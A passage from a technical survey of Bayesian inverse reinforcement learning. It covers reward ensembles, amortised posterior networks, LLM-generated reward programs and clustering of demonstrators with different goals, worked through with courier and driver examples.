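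Disagreement of this kind is a useful warning that good predictions don't guarantee a uniquely determined reward. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the reward is determined, because all members of an ensemble share the same assumptions. For example, every run of LFIRL that finds its optimum would assign the kiosk trip rewards of about 0.55 and 0.50, although many other pairs are consistent with the behaviour.

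The size of the disagreement can also be meaningless. Suppose three runs all put the canal path 0.9 above the main road, but one adds 10 to every reward and another subtracts 10. The standard deviation of any single reward is then 10, although nothing that affects Ana's choice differs between the runs. *RewardUQ* (2026), which studies reward models for language models, warns that such constants can inflate an ensemble's uncertainty and adds a penalty to each member to prevent this. Comparing the members on quantities that affect a decision, such as the difference in return between two routes, is safer.

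A neural network sometimes assigns high rewards by accident to states far from its training data, and an agent may seek out those states. Averaging an ensemble also helps with this problem because the networks rarely make this error on the same states, though the result is still a single reward function. In a small test environment, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that averaging five reward networks eliminated these failures.

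Some ensembles consist of policies instead of rewards. Disagreement-regularised imitation learning trains several policies to imitate the expert and penalises the learner where they disagree, which tends to be away from the demonstrations. This disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not uncertainty about the expert's preferences, and it depends on technical choices such as the type of action distribution. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), disagreement often stayed below the penalty threshold when learners used one of these types, so they received almost the same positive reward everywhere.

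Even a well-built ensemble isn't a reward posterior, because each member is trained to find the best fit, whereas a posterior also gives weight to explanations that fit less well. After Ana's first trip through the park, the best-fitting of the three candidates is that she dislikes grass. All the members of an ensemble of a hundred maximum-likelihood learners would return this candidate, while the posterior gives it a probability of only 0.59. Training each member on a random resample of the data, a common way to make ensembles more varied, wouldn't help, because with only one trip to draw from, every resample is identical.

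## Networks that generate reward functions

Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that MCMC and variational inference both have to be rerun whenever new observations arrive. With either method, the company has to start again with the new logs when a forty-first courier joins. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a network on many examples to learn how behaviour depends on the reward function. The trained network can then turn any courier's logs into draws from her reward posterior, often within milliseconds.

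### Training on simulated experts

The examples usually come from a simulator:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Work out how an expert with that reward function would behave, and simulate some demonstrations.
3. Repeat this many times and store each reward function with its demonstrations.
4. Train a network $q_\phi(r \mid D)$ to give a high density to the reward function that produced each set of demonstrations.
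5. Feed in the real demonstrations and draw reward functions from the output.

Suppose the company simulates 3,000 couriers at the fork in the park, 1,000 for each possible reward of the short way. About 119 of the couriers who like the grass take the long way, as do 500 of those who are indifferent and 881 of those who dislike it. The three groups make up 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59 of these 1,500 couriers. These shares match the posterior that Bayes' rule gave after Ana's first trip, but the company found them by counting, without evaluating a likelihood.

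A network replaces the counting when the logs are too varied for exact matches. Its training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p(r,D)}\big[\log q_\phi(r \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(r \mid D)\,\|\,q_\phi(r \mid D)\big)\big] + \text{constant},$$

so the loss is lowest when the output equals the posterior for every possible set of demonstrations. The KL divergence has its two arguments in the opposite order from variational inference, and this changes the errors. If the network can only output a separate normal distribution for each reward, the best fit now has the right variance for each one, even if the rewards are correlated, although it still loses the correlations. The order isn't better for every purpose. Mittal and colleagues compared the two and found that the usual variational order gave better predictions.

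Simulation also helps when the likelihood is intractable. If a person demonstrates whole movements of a robot arm, the denominator of the likelihood is an integral over every movement the person might have made. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) describes such problems as doubly intractable, because standard MCMC cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule but not the one in the likelihood. Simulation requires computing neither denominator. It can also model a courier who discounts hyperbolically or has never noticed the short route, as long as someone can program that behaviour.

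The network is trained only on simulated experts. If Ana behaves unlike all of them, it still returns a posterior, with no guarantee that it is sensible or even wide. The prior is also built into the training data, so a company that changes the prior has to retrain the network or reweight its draws.

### The cost of simulation

An older approach, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), simulates experts for one data set at a time and keeps the parameters whose simulated behaviour is close to the real behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) used it to infer reward parameters from summaries of an agent's paths. On a small test problem, the approximate methods recovered the parameters about as well as an exact method, and considerably faster.

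Step 2 takes the most computation in both approaches, because each draw from the prior requires solving a new planning problem. Moon, Do and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation* by training a single policy that takes the simulated person's parameters as an extra input. They inferred the cognitive parameters and intrinsic reward settings of people pointing and clicking with a mouse, using less than a thousandth of the computing power of existing methods.

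Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, combined such a policy with an amortised posterior. One of their simulators models a person looking for an item in a menu and has four parameters, such as how long each glance lasts and how likely the person is to remember the menu. Simulating 256 searches for each of 262,000 sampled parameter settings took an hour and a half, and training the posterior network took about ten hours. One inference then took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 37 hours for ABC.

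On simulated users, the network's estimates accounted for 74% to 87% of the variance in three of the parameters, but only 33% for the probability of noticing neighbouring items in peripheral vision. The low figure might mean that the network is inaccurate, or that search times contain little information about peripheral vision, in which case a correct posterior would be wide. For 18 real people, fitting each person separately gave a smaller error in the average search time than an earlier ABC fit to the whole group when the item was in the menu (44 versus 77 milliseconds), but a larger error when it wasn't (187 versus 66 milliseconds).

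These parameters describe a person's eyes and memory more than what the person wants. *CogFormer* (2026) explains that cognitive models suit this approach because they have few parameters and often run in milliseconds. By contrast, a reward function for a town with 100 junctions has at least 100 numbers, and each simulated courier has to plan her routes.

### Amortising the expert's decisions

A network can also learn how the expert decides and leave the inference to a sampler. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, do this for tasks such as throwing a ball at a target. The person sees the target's distance $s$ only through a noisy measurement $m$, combines it with a prior expectation, and knows that the throw $r$ will deviate from the intended action $a$. The best action minimises the expected cost $\ell$:

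$$a^* = \arg\min_a \int\!\!\int \ell(r,s)\, p(r \mid a)\, p(s \mid m)\; dr\, ds.$$

The action that minimizes expected cost has a formula only in special cases. Straub and colleagues therefore train a small network that takes the measurement and the person's parameters $\theta$ (noise levels, expectations and costs) and outputs an action. The training loss is the cost $\ell$ averaged over random draws, so training doesn't require solved examples. Training takes ten minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then uses the network as a model of the person and, given 60 recorded trials, draws 20,000 samples of $\theta$ in about ten seconds.

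This approach has advantages over a fully amortised posterior. The sampler still evaluates a likelihood, so the researcher can change the prior over $\theta$ or add trials without retraining the network, provided $\theta$ stays within the range the network was trained on. Errors in the network also do only limited damage, because they shift the predicted action instead of distorting the posterior directly. The preprint *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports a test on 100 simulated people with a quadratic cost, for which the exact best action is known. Inference with the network recovered their parameters as accurately as inference with the exact solution.

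Even the exact solution couldn't separate the noise in a person's perception from the width of their expectations, so the researchers fixed the noise at its true value. Expectations can also be hard to distinguish from costs, because someone who always throws short may expect nearer targets or dislike the effort. The method handles one decision at a time. Tasks where each choice changes the next, such as choosing a courier's route, would need a network that plans.

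### Learning from experts with known rewards

Sometimes the examples can come from real people. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the learner has demonstrations from several earlier tasks and knows the reward function for each task. The paper suggests that in a hospital, doctors' notes might state the goals of treatment. Someone would still have to turn the notes into numbers.

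Their method estimates the likelihood by looking at experts with similar rewards. If $(s_j, a_j)$ is a recorded state and action from an expert with reward function $R_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)\; K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)},$$

where the kernels $K$ and $K'$ are large for similar inputs and fall towards zero for dissimilar ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then samples reward functions from the resulting posterior. No step computes Q-values, so the learner never has to plan.

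Suppose the company knows the rewards and choices of two couriers at the fork. The short way is worth $-1$ to one, who takes the long way 88% of the time, and 1 to the other, who takes it 12% of the time. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the method estimates that a courier with a reward of $-0.5$ takes the long way 68% of the time, near the Boltzmann value of 73%. For a reward of $-3$, the estimate is still 88%, although the Boltzmann model gives 99.8%. The method can interpolate between known couriers but not extrapolate to someone with much stronger preferences.

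Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that produce the expert's behaviour as both data sets grow. They describe this as the first such guarantee for Bayesian IRL. The proof requires the known reward functions to cover the whole space of candidates, and their experiments fall far short of this. On a grid of four squares, the learner had two known reward functions, so the estimated likelihood of any candidate was a weighted average of two recorded patterns of behaviour. The demonstrations could therefore inform only the weight, which is one number, while the reward function has four. The published posterior is narrow in all four squares, so the prior or details outside the formula must be partly responsible.

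With $k$ known reward functions, the demonstrations can determine at most $k-1$ numbers. On a grid of 25 squares with three known reward functions, the agent would still head for the right corner, but the average reward was wrong in some squares. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating 25 rewards with kernels, and describe the reward with a few features instead. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed each patient's 46 measurements and the treatment into three features and used four known reward functions, the fewest that could determine three numbers. With fewer than 1,000 recorded decisions from the new expert, policies based on KD-BIRL's posterior lost less return than those based on AVRIL's, or about the same amount.

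They judge a posterior by how tightly it surrounds the true reward and by the return its samples lead to. An overconfident posterior can do well on both, so it would be useful to know how often the 90% intervals contain the true reward.

### One reward encoder for several kinds of feedback

Demonstrations need not be the only evidence about a reward function. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, extend AVRIL to four kinds of feedback. They keep its reward encoder and give each kind of feedback its own decoder, a likelihood that links it to the same rewards:

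- For demonstrations, the decoder uses the Boltzmann model.
- For comparisons, it uses the same formula, with the returns of two routes in place of Q-values.
- For ratings, a person adds some noise to a route's return and reports which of several bands it falls in. The learner also infers the edges of the bands.
- For stops, a supervisor becomes more likely to interrupt the robot as its mistakes add up.

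For stops, let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between the best Q-value at step $t$ and the Q-value of the action taken. The probability of a stop at step $\tau$, if none has happened before, is

$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau-t}\, \Delta_t\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strict the supervisor is, and $\rho$ measures how well the supervisor remembers earlier mistakes. With $\lambda = 1$, if a robot takes the main road when the canal path is better by 0.9, there is a 59% chance that the supervisor stops it immediately.

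The likelihoods of the demonstrations and comparisons multiply, so their logarithms add in a single evidence lower bound. The noise level of each likelihood determines how much a comparison counts relative to a demonstration, so nobody has to choose that weighting separately. The learner must either be given the correct noise levels or infer them too.

MAVRL is amortised in a weaker sense than the simulation methods. One network covers all states and actions, but it is fitted to one data set and must be retrained for each new courier. MAVRL also keeps AVRIL's single Q-function and the weighted link between that function and the rewards. Comparisons and ratings depend directly on the sampled rewards and don't need the link, but demonstrations and stops do. For demonstrations and stops, MAVRL may therefore share AVRIL's problem that the variances depend on the weight the user chooses.

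Baur and colleagues tested the method with simulated feedback on three grids and three control tasks. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, all four kinds of feedback together scored between 93.5 and 100. They scored 95.3 on a grid with a trap, where demonstrations alone scored 46.5, but demonstrations alone did better in the moon-landing task, with 115.7 against 93.5. Part of the improvement came from having more feedback. When the total amount was fixed, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but one informative kind was often better on the grids.

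On the grids, training took about 5 seconds, while MCMC took about 155 seconds and produced policies that were no better. The inferred rewards were less accurate than one would expect from the policies. On a grid with a cliff, the policy scored 100, but the EPIC distance between the inferred and true rewards was 0.48. This distance ignores shaping and scale, and is 0 for equivalent reward functions and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

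Using several kinds of feedback gave some protection against wrong assumptions. On two grids, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its score when Baur and colleagues corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were noisier than the learner assumed. Neither return nor EPIC distance shows whether the posterior is too wide or too narrow.

### Posteriors with several peaks

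*Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of a network that can represent rival explanations of the same behaviour. In its driving example, a robot car has to infer another driver's objective, and each driver's best move depends on the other's. An encoder turns 15 steps of observed driving into a normal distribution over hidden variables, and a second network turns each draw of these variables into an objective. The second network can turn the normal distribution, which has a single peak, into a distribution over objectives with several peaks.

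During training, a solver computes how drivers with the sampled objective would move, and the networks adjust until these movements match the recordings, which don't have to include the drivers' objectives. The networks also learn how objectives vary across drivers, and this distribution serves as the prior for the next driver.

In one test on a single-lane road, some drivers preferred a speed of about 6 metres per second and others about 14. When the road ahead was clear, the posterior for a driver's preferred speed was narrow. When a driver who preferred the higher speed was stuck behind a slower car, the posterior was wide, with several peaks, and close to the prior, as it should be when behaviour gives little evidence of the preferred speed.

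At a simulated junction, the unknown objective was the other driver's destination. Training took 14 hours, after which drawing 1,000 samples took about 7 milliseconds. In the most dangerous situation, where the other driver turned left and went first, a robot that planned with the posterior never came closer to the other car than a robot that knew the destination. A robot that planned with the single destination that best fitted the observations came closer in 17% of runs. Using the most probable destination under the posterior instead reduced this to 0.8%, so most of the gain didn't require planning with the whole distribution. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) extends the approach to images, which help when a driver has only just come into view.

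Three other kinds of generator could in principle represent an even wider range of shapes.

A normalising flow transforms a normal distribution through a series of invertible steps, so it can compute the exact density of any reward function as well as draw samples. It can learn from simulated pairs, as in the menu-search example, or by maximising the evidence lower bound. Maximising the bound needs no simulated experts, but it needs the product of likelihood and prior, and the gradient of that product, for each sampled reward function. With a Boltzmann expert, this means planning at every training step unless the flow generates Q-values, as ValueWalk does. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) describes flows that generate behaviour in reinforcement learning, for policies and imitation. No published work appears to fit a flow to the reward posterior of an IRL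 problem.

A diffusion sampler would add noise to reward functions and learn to remove it, given the demonstrations. It would need simulated pairs of rewards and demonstrations, and several passes through the network for each draw. Ji and colleagues instead add noise to actions and extract a single reward from the resulting policy. According to appliedAI, one diffusion method, neural posterior score estimation, can't evaluate the posterior density. Flow matching, a closely related method, can evaluate it, and *Flow Matching for Scalable Simulation-Based Inference* reports that it also avoids the restrictions that invertible steps place on a network's design. *Flow Matching for Posterior Inference with Simulator Feedback* (2024) reports that flow matching needs fewer steps than diffusion. Neither diffusion nor flow matching appears to have been applied to reward posteriors in IRL in published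 work.

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object one choice at a time. It could build a reward function, for example, by setting the reward at one junction and then at the next. The network learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) explains that the score can be any non-negative function, even one the network can only query. To sample reward functions from the posterior, we would use the likelihood times the prior as the score.

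At the fork, these products are 0.04 for liking the grass, 0.17 for indifference and 0.29 for dislike. A trained GFlowNet might first sample whether Ana cares about the grass, with probability 0.67 of "yes", and then sample dislike with probability 0.88. Multiplying the two gives 0.59, the posterior probability of dislike.

The GFlowNet literature, including *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024), calls the score the "reward", so if a GFlowNet sampled reward functions, each reward function would itself have a reward. Computing each score would also require solving a planning problem. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) applies the method to posteriors over Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, but there appears to be no published GFlowNet that samples reward functions in IRL. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) instead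 uses IRL to train a GFlowNet.

| Generator | What training needs | Main cost | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a solver | Recorded behaviour and a solver with computable slopes | Solving a game at every training step | Drivers' objectives, by Liu and colleagues |
| Normalising flow | Simulated pairs, or likelihood times prior with its slope | Planning for each reward function | Cognitive parameters, by Moon and colleagues |
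| Diffusion or flow matching | Simulated pairs | Planning, and several network passes per draw | None known for rewards |
| GFlowNet | Likelihood times prior | Planning for each finished reward function | None known for rewards |

A more flexible generator would help with the skewed posteriors that QVIRL's normal distribution could not represent. But where behaviour does not determine the reward, the generator could still only reproduce the prior.

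### Reward functions written as programs

All the generators so far output numbers. A language model can output a reward function as a short program, which the courier company could read and correct. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, search for such programs with an evolutionary method:

1. A language model sees some of the expert's recorded states and writes a first set of Python functions that turn a state into a number.
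2. Each program receives a fitness score, which is high if the program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to states from a random agent. The score comes from AIRL's discriminator.
3. The search picks programs with probability proportional to $e^{\text{fitness}}$. For each one, the language model sees the code, some states that the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a revised version.
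4. The search keeps the fittest programs, old or new, and repeats step 3.
5. In some tasks, an agent trains on the best program for a while. Its behaviour joins the negative examples, which exposes loopholes in the program, and the search resumes.

GRACE finally returns the single fittest program. In BabyAI, a set of small mazes with written instructions, GRACE used eight expert runs per task to find programs that ranked all the expert's successful states above the others. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents with these programs as reward functions. The table gives success rates on some of the levels. GAIL had 2,000 expert runs per task.

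| Level | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object by location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Open the matching door (new level) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| All tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Both GRACE and GAIL used only the last state of each expert run as a positive example, because these levels end on success. The programs therefore had to recognise a finished task, which is easier than inferring how an expert weighs being on time against climbing stairs. BabyAI's standard levels may also have been in the language model's training data. Sapora and colleagues added three new levels to guard against this, and GRACE fell well short of the true reward on the one shown in the table.

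On simulated robots, the search needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per task. With one of the two language models tested, GRACE's rewards led to a return of 6085 on the four-legged ant, compared with 4308 for AIRL and 6239 for the true reward. On the humanoid, which has many more measurements per state, GRACE scored 5921 and AIRL 6512. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models handle long lists of numbers poorly, and expect neural networks to remain better for images.

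The search doesn't produce programs in proportion to their posterior probability, so the surviving programs can't be treated as draws from a reward posterior. Like an ensemble of best fits, the search leaves out programs that fit slightly worse. It can also keep many near-copies of one idea because the language model often writes that idea. Like DistIRL's loss, the fitness score doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, so a program that scores 0.3 higher than another is 1.35 times as likely to be picked for revision whether the company has eight runs or 8,000.

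Suppose the language model writes ten programs to explain Ana's first trip. In eight, she dislikes grass, and in two, she is indifferent to it. Counting programs gives these explanations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. To get posterior weights, the company would merge duplicate programs and multiply each distinct program's prior probability by its likelihood, which requires planning with that program. With equal priors, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36. She likes grass in none of the programs, so that explanation gets no weight even after reweighting, although its posterior probability is 0.08.

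The company would also have to choose a prior over programs. It could give shorter programs more weight, but the discussion of Occam's razor showed that simplicity alone can favour absurd explanations. A language model might supply some of the missing assumptions, since it is trained on human writing, which reflects what people usually want. But in GRACE that knowledge affects only which programs the model proposes, and nobody has stated it as a prior that the company could inspect.

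Some of the code may be there to help agents learn rather than to describe the expert's preferences. When agents learn too slowly from a program, GRACE prompts the language model to reshape the reward so that it rises steadily along the expert's runs. This helped agents learn to open two doors in sequence.

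## When demonstrations come from people with different goals

Most of the methods so far assume that one expert produced all the demonstrations. But the courier company's logs come from forty people, and some logs don't record who made the trip.

### One reward for two drivers

Suppose the company also runs vans. Ben values speed and Carla values comfort. Both often make the same trip and can take either a fast, bumpy road or a slow, smooth one. The fast road is worth 2.2 more than the smooth road to Ben and 2.2 less to Carla. If both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, Ben takes the fast road on 90% of his trips and Carla on 10% of hers.

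If the company pools equal numbers of their trips, half the trips use the fast road, so the best-fitting single reward function assigns the two roads equal reward. It correctly predicts the 50% share, but neither driver is indifferent. A robot van that uses this reward function and picks a road at random will give each driver the wrong road half the time.

A reward posterior does not indicate this. With a flat prior and 1,000 pooled trips, the posterior for the difference in value between the roads has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. That standard deviation measures only uncertainty about a single difference that all drivers are assumed to share.

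Pooling demonstrations does less harm when people have similar goals. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Barnes and colleagues fitted a route preference function to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. That improvement is an average, so the routes could still suit some travellers badly.

### Sorting demonstrations into clusters

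A mixture model assumes that there are $K$ reward functions and that each trajectory comes from one of them:

$$p(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, p(\tau \mid r_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of trajectories that come from reward function $r_k$. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted such a model by repeating two steps:

1. For every trajectory, compute the probability that each reward function produced it.
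2. Refit each reward function, using those probabilities as weights on the trajectories.

A driver's record of nine fast trips and one smooth one is 43 million times more likely under a reward function like Ben's than under one like Carla's, whereas a single fast trip is only 9 times more likely. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* uses this approach to sort students into types by their learning behaviour.

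The user has to choose $K$. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoided this by inferring a separate reward function for every trajectory under a shared prior, but their method doesn't group similar trajectories. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do group them and leave the number of groups open. They use a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over ways to divide the trajectories. If the learner has sorted $M$ trajectories and cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ of them, the next one belongs to

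$$\text{cluster } k \text{ with probability } \frac{n_k}{M+\alpha}, \qquad \text{a new cluster with probability } \frac{\alpha}{M+\alpha}.$$

Large clusters are therefore more likely to gain members, and a higher $\alpha$ makes new clusters more likely. The reward function for each new cluster is drawn from the usual prior.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the learner has put 12 drivers in Ben's cluster and 7 in Carla's. Before the learner sees the next driver's record, the probability is 0.60 that the driver belongs to Ben's cluster, 0.35 to Carla's and 0.05 to a new one. If the record has nine smooth trips and one fast one, the driver belongs to Carla's cluster with probability 0.97. If it has five of each, the probability of a new cluster is 0.76, assuming that every rate of taking the fast road is equally likely under the prior.

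Choi and Kim's sampler alternates between two steps. It first proposes a cluster for each trajectory and accepts or rejects it according to how well the cluster's reward function explains that trajectory. It then adjusts each cluster's reward function using the gradient of the posterior. For a new demonstrator, the prior combines the reward functions found so far, weighted by cluster size, with a small probability of a new one.

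The experiment used a simulated motorway and three trajectories for each of three driving styles, one of which involved deliberately hitting other cars. The table shows how much return is lost under the true reward by following a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward.

| Method | Loss | Clusters found | Loss for a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
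| Mixture with at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Mixture with at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

Bad clustering was much worse than no clustering. The mixture with at most three clusters often got stuck in a poor solution that merged different styles, even though three was the right number. In a second test, on twelve runs of a Mario game by four players, the Dirichlet process grouped the runs into five clusters. It put one coin collector's run with those of an all-round expert and split another player's runs between two clusters.

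A Dirichlet process still puts a prior on the number of clusters. With $\alpha = 5$, the prior mean is between eight and nine clusters for 20 trajectories and about 19 for 200.

### A parallel sampler

Each step of such a sampler requires planning, so Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) divided the trajectories among several processors in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They tested their sampler on ObjectWorld, a grid of 100 squares with coloured objects. One type of expert sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the opposite. Each type supplied ten trajectories.

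On one processor, the sampler sorted all 20 trajectories correctly after 500 sweeps. With the same settings but only 300 sweeps, it found three clusters, so the result depends on running it long enough. The inferred rewards were less accurate than the clustering. After scaling to length 1, the inferred reward weights were on average 1.36 away from the true ones, only slightly closer than unrelated directions, which are 1.41 apart. A single reward function fitted to everyone was closer, at 1.19. The default grid also contained no blue objects, so the sampler could not infer from it how much the second type liked blue.

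With a third type of expert, the sampler found three clusters but often put trajectories in the wrong one. It scored 0.58 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average for random sorting. On a grid with all the relevant colours, it scored 0.48 because two of the types behaved too similarly. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes more generally that mixtures can stop being identifiable when their components overlap substantially.

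Running the sampler on eight processors made it 4.8 times faster but reduced its score on the two-type problem from 0.80 to 0.14 in runs of 100 sweeps. Each processor adjusted its own copy of a cluster's reward function, and the program then counted the copies as different clusters. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest letting one process update all the reward functions, which should prevent this.

### A code for each demonstrator

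Latent-variable models replace the list of clusters with a code (a label or short list of numbers) that describes each demonstrator. One network can then represent all the demonstrators by taking the code as an extra input.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, added a code $c$ to GAIL's policy. Nothing in GAIL's objective prevents the policy from ignoring the code, so they trained a second network $Q$ to guess the code from the behaviour and rewarded the policy when the guess was right:

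$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\tau).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes, the left-hand side is at most 0 if the policy ignores them. If one code produces Ben's choices and the other Carla's, the left-hand side reaches 0.37 after a single trip. InfoGAIL separated three kinds of circular path that GAIL had mixed up, and reproduced different driving styles from camera images in a simulator. Like GAIL, it produces a policy but no usable reward function.

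Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, did the same for AIRL, which does learn a reward. Their method, PEMIRL, has a reward function $f_\theta(s,a,m)$ that depends on a code $m$, and a network $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$ that infers the code from one trajectory. It maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\big].$$

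The first term makes each code's reward produce behaviour that matches the behaviour of the experts who share that code. The second makes it possible to infer the code from the behaviour its reward produces.

In one test, PEMIRL inferred a reward from a single demonstration of an agent going to a new place in a maze. The researchers then moved the barrier, and an agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. AIRL without a code scored −29.1 because it had learned what Yu and colleagues call an "average" reward, and policies copied from the demonstration also failed.

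PEMIRL partly separates differences across the population from uncertainty about one person. The distribution of codes across demonstrators describes the population, while $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$ describes uncertainty about who produced one trajectory. But each code has only one reward function, so PEMIRL leaves out uncertainty about what people with that code want.

More recent methods infer codes from people's comparisons of behaviour, as in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), or of language-model outputs. When each user provides only a few labels, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) recommends first training a shared encoder on everyone's unlabelled data.

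### Clusters that aren't goals

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups trajectories before inferring any rewards. Its method, CoMI-IRL, trains a network to give similar trajectories similar summaries, links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, and finds groups in the resulting graph. It then runs AIRL or GAIL on each group.

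The table compares its clustering scores, where 1 is perfect, with those of Ess-InfoGAIL, a successor to InfoGAIL that needs a fixed number of codes and a few labelled examples.

| Task (number of expert policies) | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher (6) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (6) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
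| Half-cheetah (3) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Even when demonstrations are clustered correctly, more than one reward function can explain the behaviour in each cluster. On the hopper, CoMI-IRL sorted every trajectory correctly, but the best rewards it learned still had an EPIC distance of 0.56 from the true ones, not far below the 0.71 between unrelated reward functions.

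On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters instead of six because it split each group by whether the elbow bent up or down. The true reward depends only on the fingertip, so these were two strategies for the same goal. The separate rewards had an EPIC distance of 0.71. Taking the higher of the two strategies' rewards lowered it to 0.54.

*Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) therefore explains varied behaviour with a single reward function that has several peaks. In its path-planning test, agents trained on this reward found good routes that the learner's own policy had missed. Such a reward is useful if one route closes and everyone is happy with the others. It would be wrong for Ben and Carla, whose pooled trips also have two peaks, because they have different goals.

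One person can also have several goals. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) lets the goal change at any step. A recurrent network predicts the current goal from the history so far, and the learner combines this prediction with how well each goal's reward explains the next action. The researchers tested the model on recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze. They set the number of goals to three, partly because the fit levelled off at about four, and identified the goals as seeking water, going home and exploring. A learner that gave each trajectory one fixed goal would have had to blend these three. The model predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier method that also allowed switching.

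Differences in skill can also look like differences in goals. A driver who takes the fast road 75% of the time may care half as much about speed as Ben, or care just as much but choose half as reliably. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method for learning from several demonstrators without assuming that any of them is optimal.

### Telling a mixed population from an uncertain reward

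With one trip per driver, a population of Bens and Carlas looks exactly like a population of indifferent drivers. Rawat and Rust describe a third explanation, from economics, in which each person always makes the best choice, but the reward includes a random part that only that person sees and that changes every time. With a suitable distribution for this random part, the choice probabilities are the same as those of a maximum-causal-entropy expert.

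Repeated choices by the same driver distinguish lasting differences between drivers from the other two explanations. Ben and Carla each make the same choice on two trips 82% of the time, while indifferent drivers do so 50% of the time. This comparison requires logs that record which trips belong to the same driver, and the circumstances must be comparable. If Ben carries frozen food and Carla carries cakes, they may have the same reward function but choose differently because of their cargo.

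Even then, short records may not be enough to determine how goals are distributed in the population. For example, one population could be an equal mix of Bens and Carlas, while in another 32% always take the fast road, 32% always take the smooth one and 36% are indifferent. Any given record of up to three trips has the same probability in both populations. The probabilities first differ at four trips, when the chance of four fast ones is 32.8% in the first population and 34.3% in the second.

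Research on choice models gives more general conditions:

- *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) studies people who consider different sets of options. It proves that three choices per person are enough if the groups' choice probabilities are linearly independent, which three groups choosing between two roads can't satisfy.
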